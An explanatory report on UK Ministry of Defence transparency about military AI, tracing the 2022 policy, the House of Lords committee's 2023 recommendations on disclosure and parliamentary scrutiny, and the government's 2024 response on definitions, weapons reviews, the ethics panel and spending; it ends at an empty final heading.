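# The UK Ministry of Defence and the House of Lords on disclosing military AI

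## The 2022 policy and what it promised to disclose

In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to be as open about its use of AI as national security allows. A House of Lords committee reported in *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023 that it had not yet seen this openness in practice, and asked the government to publish more and give Parliament a stronger role. The Ministry's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted some requests, refused others and kept sensitive matters to private channels.

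Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned British spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. They also describe an August 2026 agreement that lets the UK train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. They want safeguards that include mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces deploy AI.

### The bodies and rules involved

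The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are small groups of members who take evidence on a subject and publish a report with recommendations. The government has two months to reply and may reject any or all of the recommendations. According to Computer Weekly, the House established the Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee (the Committee) on 31 January 2023. Lord Lisvane chaired it.

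An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can carry out some or all of the steps of identifying, selecting and attacking a target without further human action. The UK has no official definition of the term. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) records that the Ministry told the Committee a narrow definition could soon go out of date and get in the way of international talks. The Ministry does use a scale of autonomy, which ranges from systems operated by a person to systems that make independent decisions within goals that people have set.

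A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published on the same day as the policy on openness, puts operational and decision support in a separate category between military capability and the back office. One of its examples is Project SPOTTER, which finds objects of interest in classified satellite images so that analysts know where to look first. Such software can influence what a commander decides to attack, although it does not fire weapons itself.

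Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In the UK, serving military lawyers at the Ministry's doctrine centre carry out these reviews. Their findings then go into the instructions for using the weapon, as the defence minister Baroness Goldie explained in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The Ministry has offered the reviews as an assurance to the British public, commanders and allies that UK weapons are lawful, but its 2022 policy does not promise to publish them. The policy also leaves open whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" and so needs a review.

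The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives members of the public a general right to information that public authorities hold, with exemptions. Section 26 exempts information if its release would, or would be likely to, prejudice the defence of the British Islands or the capability, effectiveness or security of the armed forces. This exemption is "qualified", which means that an authority relying on it must also weigh the public interest in withholding the information against the public interest in releasing it, as the law firm Birketts explains in *In the public interest*. The separate exemption for national security, section 24, is also qualified, according to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Freedom of Information exemptions*. Information from or about the special forces falls under an absolute exemption, which doesn't require the authority to weigh the public interest.

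The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains the defence exemption in *Section 26*. An authority has to show a causal link between releasing the information and a real harm. "Would prejudice" means the harm is more probable than not, while "would be likely to prejudice" means there is a real and significant risk, which may be below 50 per cent. The authority may also refuse to say whether it holds the information if that answer would itself do harm.

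Three cases in the ICO guidance show how much the exemption can cover:

- A requester asked for JSP 900, the UK's targeting policy. The Ministry released a redacted copy and withheld the rest, although the edition was an old one, because the tactics in it were still current. The Commissioner accepted that disclosure would harm the forces.
- In 2014 a tribunal allowed the Ministry to neither confirm nor deny that it held a list of directed energy and other non-lethal weapons available to it. An enemy could use the answer to plan countermeasures, or to learn that it needed none.
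- In 2013 a tribunal ruled on requests about British armed drones in Afghanistan. It saw "significant public interest in transparency" about their use, but found that the withheld details would not inform the debate and that releasing them would put soldiers' lives at risk.

The tribunal in the drone case stressed that the fighting was still going on, and the ICO tells authorities to consider the timing of a request and the age of the information. A general description of a system in peacetime should therefore be easier to obtain than its tactics in a war. This may not always hold, because in the directed energy weapons case the secret was whether the capability existed. Still, the Act lets a dissatisfied requester go to a regulator and then a tribunal, both outside the Ministry, which can overturn a refusal.

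### What the Ministry wrote about openness

The main text is the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), called the 2022 policy below. Jeremy Quin, then minister for defence procurement, presented it to Parliament on 15 June 2022. His statement, *Defence AI Strategy Launch* (Quin, 2022), described a framework of controls for all military AI that would provide "assurance to the public and our partners".

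At its centre are five ethical principles. The Ministry wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, which describes the work in CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). It took 18 months and drew on more than 100 people and organisations, some of them critics of the defence sector. In short, the principles are:

1. **Human-centricity.** The Ministry must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action.
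2. **Responsibility.** Named people must answer for a system's outcomes and have clear means of controlling it.
3. **Understanding.** The relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
4. **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them.
5. **Reliability.** The system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

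The Ministry of Defence applied all five principles "from back office to decision support and battlespace capabilities". Under the second principle, it said that sorting and filtering information for decision-makers can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Any commitment to openness in the principles therefore applies to targeting software as much as to weapons.

The broadest pledge is in a passage on implementation, where the Ministry undertook to be transparent and to welcome challenge from industry, academia, civil society, international partners and allies. The list does not include Parliament. Elsewhere in the document, the Ministry referred to its "commitment to transparency and consultation with industry and allies", which is a narrower group.

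The more careful wording is under the third principle, which is mostly about the Ministry of Defence's own staff, who need to know what a system is for, where it should not be used and how it may fail. The Ministry extended this requirement to suppliers, allied forces and civilians because public consent depends on a shared understanding. It wrote that absolute transparency about the workings of each system is "neither desirable nor practicable". But it promised to be "as transparent as possible", subject to "the necessary constraints" of national security, about what the systems do, how it intends to use them, and its processes for making sure that the results are beneficial.

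A hypothetical program might mark vehicles in drone footage. Under the Ministry's wording, the public should be able to learn that it marks vehicles, that an analyst checks each mark before anyone acts on it, and what kind of testing the program had to pass. The Ministry could withhold the model's design and the data behind it. The wording does not make clear whether the Ministry should disclose the program's error rate. There is a reason to publish the rate, because it is the evidence that a safeguard works, but a breakdown by weather or terrain would also show an enemy where to hide.

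The refusal of *absolute* transparency about workings also clarifies little. Hardly anyone asks for every detail of every system, and readers still do not know how much partial disclosure to expect.

The 2022 policy also set up no process for turning the promise into publications. The Ministry gave its second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, oversight of the ethical framework, and said that each of its main budget-holding organisations would have an officer accountable for putting AI ethics into practice, but it made nobody responsible for publishing information about particular systems. It set no timetable; the only publication it dated was a joint report with the CDEI, intended for 2022, on how they had consulted about the principles. It also named no one to judge whether "the necessary constraints" required withholding particular information, which in practice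 leaves the judgement with the Ministry. An outsider who disagrees can make a freedom of information request, but the tests under the Act are whether release would cause harm and where the public interest lies, not whether the Ministry has been as transparent as possible.

The strategy published alongside the policy is somewhat more concrete. The Ministry of Defence promised to be transparent about how it uses AI, and to publish as much as possible about key safeguards, such as its approach to the difficulties of testing AI. It could publish that approach in full without releasing any test results. Both promises appear in a chapter on partnership with the AI industry, where the stated concern is that academics and companies will not work with a ministry they distrust. The Ministry also offered to share good practice on testing and weapons reviews with foreign governments, possibly including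 case studies, "where appropriate".

### Context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to the Ministry, this could be real-time supervision by a person or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", meaning that people set limits in advance and the weapon acts within them without anyone watching each attack. Outsiders can check very little unless they know what the standard means in a given case.

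The Ministry gives the example of defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, which may arrive too fast for a human to react. A defensive system might have to detect the threat and open fire by itself. The Ministry argued that requiring live supervision in such a case could unnecessarily constrain performance. The argument is strong for a ship at sea shooting at missiles, but harder to apply to a weapon that searches for people or vehicles on land, where far more depends on how tightly someone has set its limits. The Ministry answered that the right degree of control has to be decided case by case.

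In the same document, the Ministry of Defence stated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them. It ruled out only weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and parameters set beforehand can count as involvement. The policy could therefore allow a weapon that picks and strikes its own targets inside a fixed area for a fixed time, though many people would call it autonomous. To judge how much the assurance means for a particular weapon, one would need to know roughly what its parameters are and who sets them.

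The Ministry had not finished working this out in 2022. When asked that September about plans to elaborate the concept, Baroness Goldie replied that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to deliver the policy and that this would include "further elaboration" (Parallel Parliament). The following year the campaign group Article 36 (2023) pressed the government, in evidence to the Committee, to clarify what the phrase should entail. The Ministry later repeated the standard in its internal rules, *JSP 936 Part 1*.

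### The Ethics Advisory Panel in 2022

The Ministry set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel while it was drafting the principles, with help from the CDEI. An annex to the 2022 policy calls it an informal advisory board to the second permanent secretary, then Laurence Lee. Lee both received the panel's advice and chaired its meetings. The Ministry chose the members. Of the 15 on the published list, five, including Lee, held posts in the Ministry or the armed forces. The others included academics in law, ethics and computing, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36.

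The panel could advise and scrutinise but had no power to decide. By June 2022 it had met three times, and the Ministry of Defence credited it with a key role in shaping the principles. The Ministry also acknowledged that the panel had taken no part in its policy on AI safety or on lethal autonomous weapons, the most contested military use of AI. This fits poorly with the strategy, which listed the panel first among the forums through which the Ministry would encourage scrutiny of its use of AI. The 2022 policy names the panel's members but does not commit to publishing their advice or the minutes of their meetings.

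### What is disclosed, and to whom

People who argue about "transparency" in military AI often mean different things by it. One may want a public list of systems, while another may want a closed briefing for members of Parliament on how often a system fails. The grid below shows the 2022 policy's position on disclosing each kind of information to each group that might receive it. Neither the Ministry nor the Committee produced the grid.

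| Kind of information | The public | Parliament in private | Officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** what the system does | As open as possible | No provision | Whatever national security requires the Ministry to withhold |
| **Human role:** who decides what, and when | As open as possible, as part of intended use | No provision | As above; probably includes exact operating limits |
| **Safeguards:** reviews, rules, methods of testing | As open as possible | No provision | As above |
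| **Test results:** error rates, known failures | No clear promise | No provision | Enough to satisfy those responsible that the system works |
| **Technical detail:** design, data, code | No full disclosure | No provision | Enough to audit the system or its outputs |

The middle column is empty because the 2022 policy does not provide for telling members of Parliament, in confidence, information that cannot be made public. Much of the later disagreement is about that column and the row for test results.

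The rows are not in strict order from harmless to secret. The Ministry of Defence's account of Project SPOTTER disclosed the tool's purpose, the analysts' role and even the names of the open-source algorithms its developers had tried. The ministry wrote that the tool makes intelligence reporting more efficient and timely, but gave no figure for how often the tool is wrong.

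## The Lords committee's case for publication and parliamentary scrutiny

The House of Lords appointed the Committee about seven months after the Ministry published the 2022 policy. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the inquiry. The Committee issued a call for evidence on 6 March 2023, according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*, and began hearings the same month. It took oral evidence from 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that monitors British military drones, sent one of the submissions. The members also visited Scotland and Cambridge, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*. The Ministry briefed them in private. The Committee published its report on 1 December 2023.

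Some of the committee's members had held senior posts in the department they were examining. Lord Browne of Ladyton was a former defence secretary, Lord Hamilton of Epsom a former defence minister and Lord Houghton of Richmond a former head of the armed forces. Lord Lisvane had been clerk to the House of Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) consists of the transcripts of its public hearings. On 7 September the committee questioned the Ministry's witnesses: James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement; Paul Lincoln, who had succeeded Laurence Lee as second permanent secretary; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command.

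### Weapons, and the software behind them

The 2022 policy covered all of the Ministry's AI, but the Committee examined AI in weapon systems, and its call for evidence concentrated on autonomous weapons. The inquiry largely left out software that only recommends targets to a person.

Several witnesses thought such software raised the same problems. At the Committee's hearing on 27 April, Lord Mitchell asked about AI that analyses intelligence which later informs the use of a weapon. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International replied that it would raise the same questions as an autonomous weapon, such as whether anyone can audit the system and who answers for a catastrophic mistake. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches human-machine teams at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, advised the British government to look beyond weapons. He expected decision support to be among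 the first military uses of AI, and told the Committee on 25 May that this route to the use of weapons was "a little more disguised".

In September Lord Triesman asked the Ministry which AI systems it used in targeting, and whether it compared their performance with people's. Copinger-Symes answered that several systems were in development, particularly for recognition tasks, but most were still at the research stage. The forces had used commercial tools during the evacuation from Sudan to find safe places and gatherings of civilians. He said the Ministry did compare new systems with the old method, such as ten analysts looking at the same images. He gave no results and did not name any of the targeting systems.

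### The argument from democratic endorsement

The Committee argued that the government must win and keep "public confidence and democratic endorsement" for military AI, especially for autonomous weapons. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, this would mean increasing public understanding and giving Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons. The Committee saw "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate".

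Endorsement means little unless people know what they are endorsing. The Committee therefore said that Parliament's capacity for oversight depends on the information it receives and on its ability to hold ministers to account and anticipate issues "rather than reacting after the event".

The Ministry's own evidence on procurement is a reason to worry about the timing of scrutiny. Lincoln said in September that the Ministry wanted to take no more than three years over software projects, and that a new process had cut the average time to reach a contract from about 240 days to 120. The Committee reported ten months after it was appointed, and the government then had two months to reply. If members first heard of a program when the forces began to use it, a similar inquiry would produce advice about a year into its use. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lisvane welcomed an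 early debate on "a fast-moving subject" (Hansard, 2024).

The Committee accepted that parts of the policy may be highly sensitive, but replied that "there are established ways of dealing with such information" and that ministers should not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The recommendation doesn't list these established ways, though the Ministry's private briefings to the Committee are an obvious example. Such briefings can help Parliament to question ministers, but members can't pass on what they hear, so the public learns nothing from them directly. The Committee's case therefore depends on publication as well as private access. It is also unclear how Parliament would give its endorsement, since the recommendation on parliamentary scrutiny does not call for a vote.

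### The seven requests

The Ministry of Defence reprinted the committee's recommendations, with their paragraph numbers from the 2023 report, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Seven requests concern disclosure.

| Paragraph | What the Committee asked for | Publication or access by Parliament? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Annual figures for spending on AI in defence | Publication |
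| 53–54 | Operational definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapon systems | Publication, of a policy and not of facts about any weapon |
| 183 | Proof that the Ministry has an effective system of Article 36 reviews for AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Access by Parliament, in public or in private |
| 247 | The Ethics Advisory Panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and an annual transparency report | Publication |
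| 248 | A wider remit for the panel, to cover armed conflict and autonomous weapons | Neither directly, but the panel's published papers would cover more |
| 250 | Parliamentary time, and enough information for select committees to examine AI policy | Access by Parliament, including to sensitive material |
| 251 | Engagement with the public on AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Neither directly, though the Ministry would have to tell people something |

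The committee's requests about spending, the panel's papers and parliamentary time apply to military AI in general, including targeting software. Its requests about weapons reviews and public engagement apply only to autonomous weapons.

None of the seven is a request to publish error rates, test results or the design of a system. The strongest warning against disclosure at the hearings was about design. Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, said in May that anyone who opens up an AI system and summarises what it does has "kind of given the game away to the adversary", who can then tamper with the data. An enemy could do much less with a set of minutes or a department-wide spending total.

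The Committee's request for spending figures was probably its most modest. It said that without the figures it was difficult to judge whether the Ministry was spending an appropriate amount, or to compare the UK with other countries. It wanted them included in a statistical series that the Ministry already published.

### Why definitions matter for disclosure

The Committee calls a weapon "fully" autonomous if an operator only has to activate it, after which it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on its own. A "partially" autonomous system has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement.

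A definition lets outsiders check what ministers say without revealing anything about a particular weapon. For example, Cartlidge told the Committee that Phalanx, a gun that protects Royal Navy ships from missiles and aircraft, was not fully autonomous because a commander has to decide to switch it on. He repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons. Lord Fairfax of Cameron thought Phalanx was fully autonomous "once it is turned on". The Committee's definition also concerns what a weapon does once activated, so Phalanx would arguably meet it, at least when firing at an aircraft with people on board. Under that definition, the Ministry could no longer say that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons without explaining Phalanx.

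Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained in April that states had set "almost sci-fi requirements" for calling a weapon autonomous. This left them free to develop and test such weapons under other names. Christian Enemark, an international relations scholar at the University of Southampton, saw obvious awkwardness about the term in British policy, according to the Committee's transcript of 29 June.

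Others cared less about definitions. Paddy Walker, a researcher in modern war studies at the University of Buckingham, advised the Committee on 8 June not to get "too hung up" on precise wording. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out on 29 June that treaty negotiations almost never begin with a definition, because the parties work one out as they negotiate. That is a fair objection to delaying a treaty until everyone agrees on terms, but it has less force against a national definition for use in Parliament. Yusef also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate" human control because it leaves open who decides what is appropriate, to whom the decision is transparent and how anyone verifies it.

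A definition would not solve every problem of disclosure. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute described manufacturers who advertise a weapon as fully autonomous because this helps sales, then say after the publicity that people still control it. When a weapon can operate either autonomously or under human control, as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone can, outsiders may not know which mode the operator used and would need a record of the attack to find out.

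### Article 36 reviews

In September, Lord Browne asked the Ministry whether a "black box" system, which even its makers do not understand, could pass an Article 36 review. He also asked when the UK would resume publishing review outcomes, which he said it had once done and the Americans still did. Lincoln described the review process and said that a weapon had to be demonstrably reliable to pass. Cartlidge said only that publication was subject to national security, as it would have been when Browne was defence secretary. Neither witness confirmed or disputed Browne's account of past practice.

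The Ministry also struggled to say how long a review takes. When the Bishop of Coventry asked, Copinger-Symes promised to come back with an answer. Cartlidge later said, after a note from officials, that he was not sure the Ministry had a database of average times. An urgent review could happen very quickly and a complex one could take far longer. Lisvane asked for a written account of the process, with real weapons as examples.

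AI makes these reviews harder because software changes. Blanchard said that an upgrade may give a weapon abilities that the original review did not consider. He added that the US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change but does not define the word. Copinger-Symes told the Committee that the Ministry was looking at how to check systems that learn in the field, and that it was "probably not there yet". The Committee therefore wanted proof of a system with thresholds for triggering a new review.

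The recommendation asked for less than Browne had. Parliament would see evidence that the system of reviews works, but the Ministry would not have to publish the outcome for any weapon. A general account of the procedure might be enough, although it is hard to see how anyone could judge the system "effective" without looking at some cases.

### The Ethics Advisory Panel

The closest questions about transparency concerned the panel. In April, Browne asked Taddeo, who was a member, whether she was comfortable with how it worked. He could find nothing about what its members had said at their meetings, and said there was "no transparency at all about what ethical advice was actually shared". He also asked how the Ministry had chosen the members and whether it funded any of the academics among them.

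Taddeo said she had played no part in the selection, and volunteered that the Ministry's research laboratory funded some of her work. She defended the panel as a good-faith effort to bring in outside expertise. She said its members commented on drafts, often on particular words, and that the Ministry took the comments very seriously. But she agreed that the panel's processes, notes and records could be more transparent, and said this came up whenever it met.

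She also wanted a separate board, "with a stick", that could veto or review what the Ministry did. When Browne asked if an independent and transparent body should review and report on how the Ministry applied its principles, Taddeo and Blanchard both said yes. The Committee's two recommendations on the panel are much milder. They would open this advisory body to public view and let it consider autonomous weapons, but give it no power over decisions.

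Paragraph 247 also contains the Committee's main finding on openness. The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the Committee wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case". The evidence on the panel supports this finding well, since one of the panel's members shared the complaint. There is also evidence that the Ministry cooperated with the inquiry. Lisvane thanked its officials for written evidence that he called extremely helpful, and the private briefings gave members information that the public did not have.

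The Ministry was changing its practice on the panel before the report came out. At the panel's sixth meeting, on 15 September 2023, the second permanent secretary said the Ministry wanted to publish the minutes proactively, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). He noted the Lords inquiry and the growing interest in the panel's work. He had given evidence eight days earlier, so the inquiry may well have encouraged the decision.

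### Consulting the public

Browne said in May that the UK had held no public consultation on its appetite for weapons that can operate autonomously. He contrasted this with bioengineering, where governments had funded research into the ethics alongside the science, and the discussion had led to the creation of regulators. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, agreed. He mainly recommended a funded body with the authority to bring people together and work with the Ministry to inform the public. He warned that without one, the media and people without expertise would control the discussion. Calder cautioned that such discussions achieve little when abstract, and wanted them to deal with physical actions such as firing a weapon.

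Following that advice requires some disclosure, because people can discuss a specific action only if the Ministry tells them roughly what its systems do and where a person intervenes. The Committee recommended that the government engage with the public, but that recommendation did not specify a consultation or include Ramchurn's proposal for a new body.

### Drone Wars UK's criticism

Drone Wars UK welcomed much of the report. It had long called for the Ministry to widen the panel's remit and publish its papers, and it considered the recommendation on human control perhaps the most important. But in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), it called the conclusions "hardly radical". As a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, it wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Committee called for an international agreement to prohibit weapons that could not comply with humanitarian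 law, which might still allow some autonomous weapons that target people.

The group attributed this caution to the committee's membership, which came entirely from the political and military establishment. It thought such a committee was never likely to oppose new weapons, and that the report was in many respects a guide to introducing them with public support. It also wrote that some members seemed to struggle with the technology. The transcripts support this to some extent, and not only on technical matters. In April, Houghton referred to the weapons review as "something 38 or 36" and said he had not really known what it was. If a former head of the armed forces was unfamiliar with the main legal check on new weapons, other members of Parliament probably need much more information to scrutinise it.

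The members' backgrounds also helped the Committee's case. Browne could press ministers on publication having held their office himself, and Drone Wars UK expected the Committee's credibility within the establishment to make its recommendations hard for the government to avoid.

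## The government's case for limits

The government replied to the 2023 report on 21 February 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024), nearly three weeks after its two-month deadline. The House of Lords debated the report and the reply on 19 April. Lord Minto, a defence minister, answered for the government.

The Ministry of Defence thanked the Committee warmly and wrote that "proceed with caution" mirrored its own approach. Of the seven requests on disclosure, it at least mostly accepted the two about the Ethics Advisory Panel. It accepted three others in principle without explaining how it would meet them, and wholly or largely refused the remaining two.

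| Request | Reply | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the panel's papers (247) | Accepted for minutes, membership and terms of reference; regular reporting under consideration | None given |
| Widen the panel's remit (248) | Accepted, as something the terms of reference already allowed | None given |
| Prove that weapons reviews work (183) | Accepted in principle, without thresholds for a new review | The Ministry was still working out how to review systems that learn |
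| Give Parliament time and information (250) | Accepted in principle, without naming a mechanism | Secrecy |
| Publish annual AI spending (17) | Accepted in principle, without figures or a date | Practical difficulty |
| Engage with the public (251) | Largely refused: no public consultation or polling | Constraints of defence work, and custom |
| Define autonomous weapons (53–54) | Refused | Bargaining with other states |

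Only the government's arguments about secrecy and the constraints of defence work concern the security of information. The government also worried that other states would use an official definition against the UK in negotiations. It argued that spending was hard to calculate, not that publishing the figure would do harm.

### What the government accepted

The government conceded that it had "more to do" on the panel. It promised to publish the minutes of all six meetings soon but made no promise about agendas. Minto told the Lords in April that the Ministry had just published the minutes. The government did not agree to an annual transparency report but said it was examining "options for delivering regular transparency reporting".

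The government thought autonomous weapons and the use of AI in armed conflict were already within the panel's terms of reference, which cover "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" for ethical AI in defence. That may be so, but the panel had taken no part in the Ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Advising on a framework is also different from reviewing how the forces apply it. The panel had made a start on such reviews in September 2023, when it considered a report on how three research projects had applied the ethical principles. The government was still deciding how far an independent group of experts could examine sensitive military uses.

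### Secrecy and private channels

The government's main caveat, given in its answer on parliamentary scrutiny, covers cases where "national security considerations prevail", such as classified programmes. In those cases, it promised to share "suitable information" with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms". It cited the Ministry's cooperation with the inquiry as evidence of good faith.

This position is reasonable, but the government did not name the mechanisms or say who decides what is suitable, which in practice leaves both choices with the Ministry. The private briefings to the Committee were for a single inquiry, and the government did not say in its reply which members would receive future briefings, or how often. It also did not address the request for time in the parliamentary timetable.

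The Ministry of Defence described weapons review as a process that continues as a system develops. It said a new review "would be appropriate" if an update made "material changes" to a weapon. The Committee had asked for thresholds, but "material" is no more precise than "substantial", the American term that Alexander Blanchard had complained about at the hearings. The government also promised to remain transparent about its "governance processes", but that wording doesn't cover the outcomes of reviews, which Lord Browne had wanted the Ministry to publish.

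The government's reply on public engagement relied partly on security and partly on habit. It wrote that defence work limits outside engagement more than other departments' work does, and that consulting or polling the public at large was "not widespread practice within Defence". It pointed to the panel, to contacts with academics and civil society, to events such as an annual AI summit, and to a government survey of attitudes to data and AI in general. Secrecy would prevent a consultation on the operating limits of a particular missile, but it is much less of an obstacle to asking people whether a weapon should ever choose a human target by itself. In the April debate Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, cited the Warnock commission on IVF as proof that the UK knew how to engage the public on a frightening new technology.

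### Definitions

The government gave its fullest argument when it refused to define autonomous weapon systems. It wrote that people debating these weapons strongly tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain types. It thought the effect would threaten British interests "at the worst possible time", with Russia at war in Ukraine, though it did not accuse the Committee of wanting such a treaty.

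The government also objected to the Committee's definitions because they depend on what a weapon can do, whatever controls apply to it. Suppose a drone's software could select and attack targets alone, but the armed forces have locked it so that a person must approve each strike. The drone still has the potential to act alone, so a ban based on these definitions might cover it. The government called this "an unacceptable constraint".

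Finally, it expected adversaries to use treaties and international pressure to hold back British research while ignoring the rules themselves. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbench peer, made a similar case in the debate (Hansard, 2024). He recalled that the UK had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions while some serious military powers, including an ally, had not. Earl Attlee, a Conservative, said that if an enemy jammed the link between drones and their operators in a war of survival, a country whose drones could pick their own targets would have to let them do so or risk losing.

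These are good reasons to be wary of a treaty that only law-abiding states would observe, but weaker reasons to refuse a working definition for use in Westminster, which would ban nothing by itself. The government could have published a definition and stated its opposition to a ban in the same document. The Committee had pointed out that other states and organisations already had flexible definitions, and the government did not show that these had harmed any of them. Minto used the phrase "a gift to our adversaries" about the swift international agreement that the Committee wanted, not about a definition. On definitions, he argued that humanitarian law already governed these weapons, so defining them would not make their use any more lawful.

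Another reason Attlee was "relaxed" about the lack of a definition was that a fixed wording might leave out unforeseen developments. Browne had already answered that objection by saying the Committee would have accepted a provisional definition that changed with the technology, which would at least have shown the government's current thinking. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the Labour opposition, said the lack of a definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder, and asked whether ministers would consider an agreed framework instead. Minto did not take up the suggestion.

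In the debate, Lord Hamilton said that Phalanx, the naval gun the Committee and the Ministry had disagreed about at the hearings, could work as "a completely automated weapons system". He said he would be surprised if the navy were not using it that way against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. About an hour later, Minto repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones thought the lack of a definition allowed the government to say so.

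International talks have since produced a wording much like the Committee's. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which the government considers the best forum for the subject, provisionally agreed it in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The text describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Nothing is final until the states agree on everything. A month earlier, the United Kingdom (2025) had backed the draft as the basis for further talks, including on how to characterise the weapons.

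The draft partly confirms the government's prediction, because it begins by describing the weapons and then prohibits some of them. However, the prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. The government says existing law already forbids their use. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the Ministry's standard.

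According to the UN's GGE on LAWS, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. A British weapon that people control only through parameters set beforehand could therefore meet the Ministry's standard and still be a lethal autonomous weapon by the group's definition.

The UK has been slower than some allies to move from talks to negotiation. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the campaign group Article 36 criticised Britain for not joining them, since ministers had repeatedly said they preferred this forum. The UK still has no official definition of its own.

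### Spending

The government agreed that statistics on AI spending would be useful and promised "as much transparency as possible". But it said AI is usually one component of a larger system, so its cost is hard to separate from the cost of the whole. The Ministry of Defence compared the task to putting a value on the AI in a smartphone. It was exploring "medium-term solutions" and planned to make AI a "subcategory of spend" in its purchasing.

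Five days after the reply, James Cartlidge answered a written question about how much the department had spent on AI development each year since 2016. His answer, recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave no figure. He said only that the Defence AI Centre was monitoring over 250 projects and that work was under way to separate out the costs.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbench peer, took the government's side in April. He was not convinced by the Committee's request because he expected AI to become ubiquitous and "financially impossible to demarcate". In the same debate, however, Minto said the Ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year and £115 million over three years. He put investment outside "raw research" at probably nearer £400 million, and counted some 250 projects under way or about to start.

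Minto did not explain how the Ministry had arrived at £400 million or what period it covered, but the figures still weaken the practical objection. The Ministry could evidently count its spending on research and was willing to estimate the rest. It could publish such an estimate every year, with the rule for what counts as AI. The estimate would be too rough to compare precisely with other countries' spending, but it would show Parliament whether spending was rising and roughly how fast.

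Since then, the official figures have been hard to reconcile. In April 2025, the Ministry of Defence (2025) reported over 400 AI-related projects and programmes. When asked in January 2026 how many AI contracts it had awarded since July 2024, the Ministry of Defence (2026) answered two, and added that many contracts not classified as AI would contain some. Stevens's point about demarcation is fair here, because a count based on a narrow label can be accurate but give little indication of how much AI the forces are buying. That same month, ministers put spending on uncrewed systems at over £450 million, according to Parallel Parliament, but this category includes equipment as well as the software that runs it.

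The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) has the most detail. For the four financial years to 2029/30 it allots:

- £100 million to Taskforce RAID, a new team meant to get AI to the armed forces quickly
- £100 million to Project FRONTIER, which provides decision-support software, and related work
- £80 million to applications that help army commanders make decisions
- £20 million to AI for handling underwater surveillance data.

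These add up to £300 million, but the Ministry wrote that its AI investment would be "much larger" because so much of it is part of other programmes. One of them is the Digital Targeting Web, a £1.8 billion programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that the forces can strike faster. The plan describes AI as essential to the programme but doesn't give AI's share of the cost. These figures therefore don't show how much the UK spends on AI for choosing targets.

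These figures are also plans, whereas the Committee asked for annual spending. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) told a questioner that £7.2 million of the £200 million for its AI investment fund and associated initiatives, less than 4 per cent, was "existing committed activity". The Ministry must report to Parliament each year on progress against the whole investment plan, starting by July 2027. Those reports could include a total for AI, but the plan doesn't require one.

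### Whether Parliament can keep up

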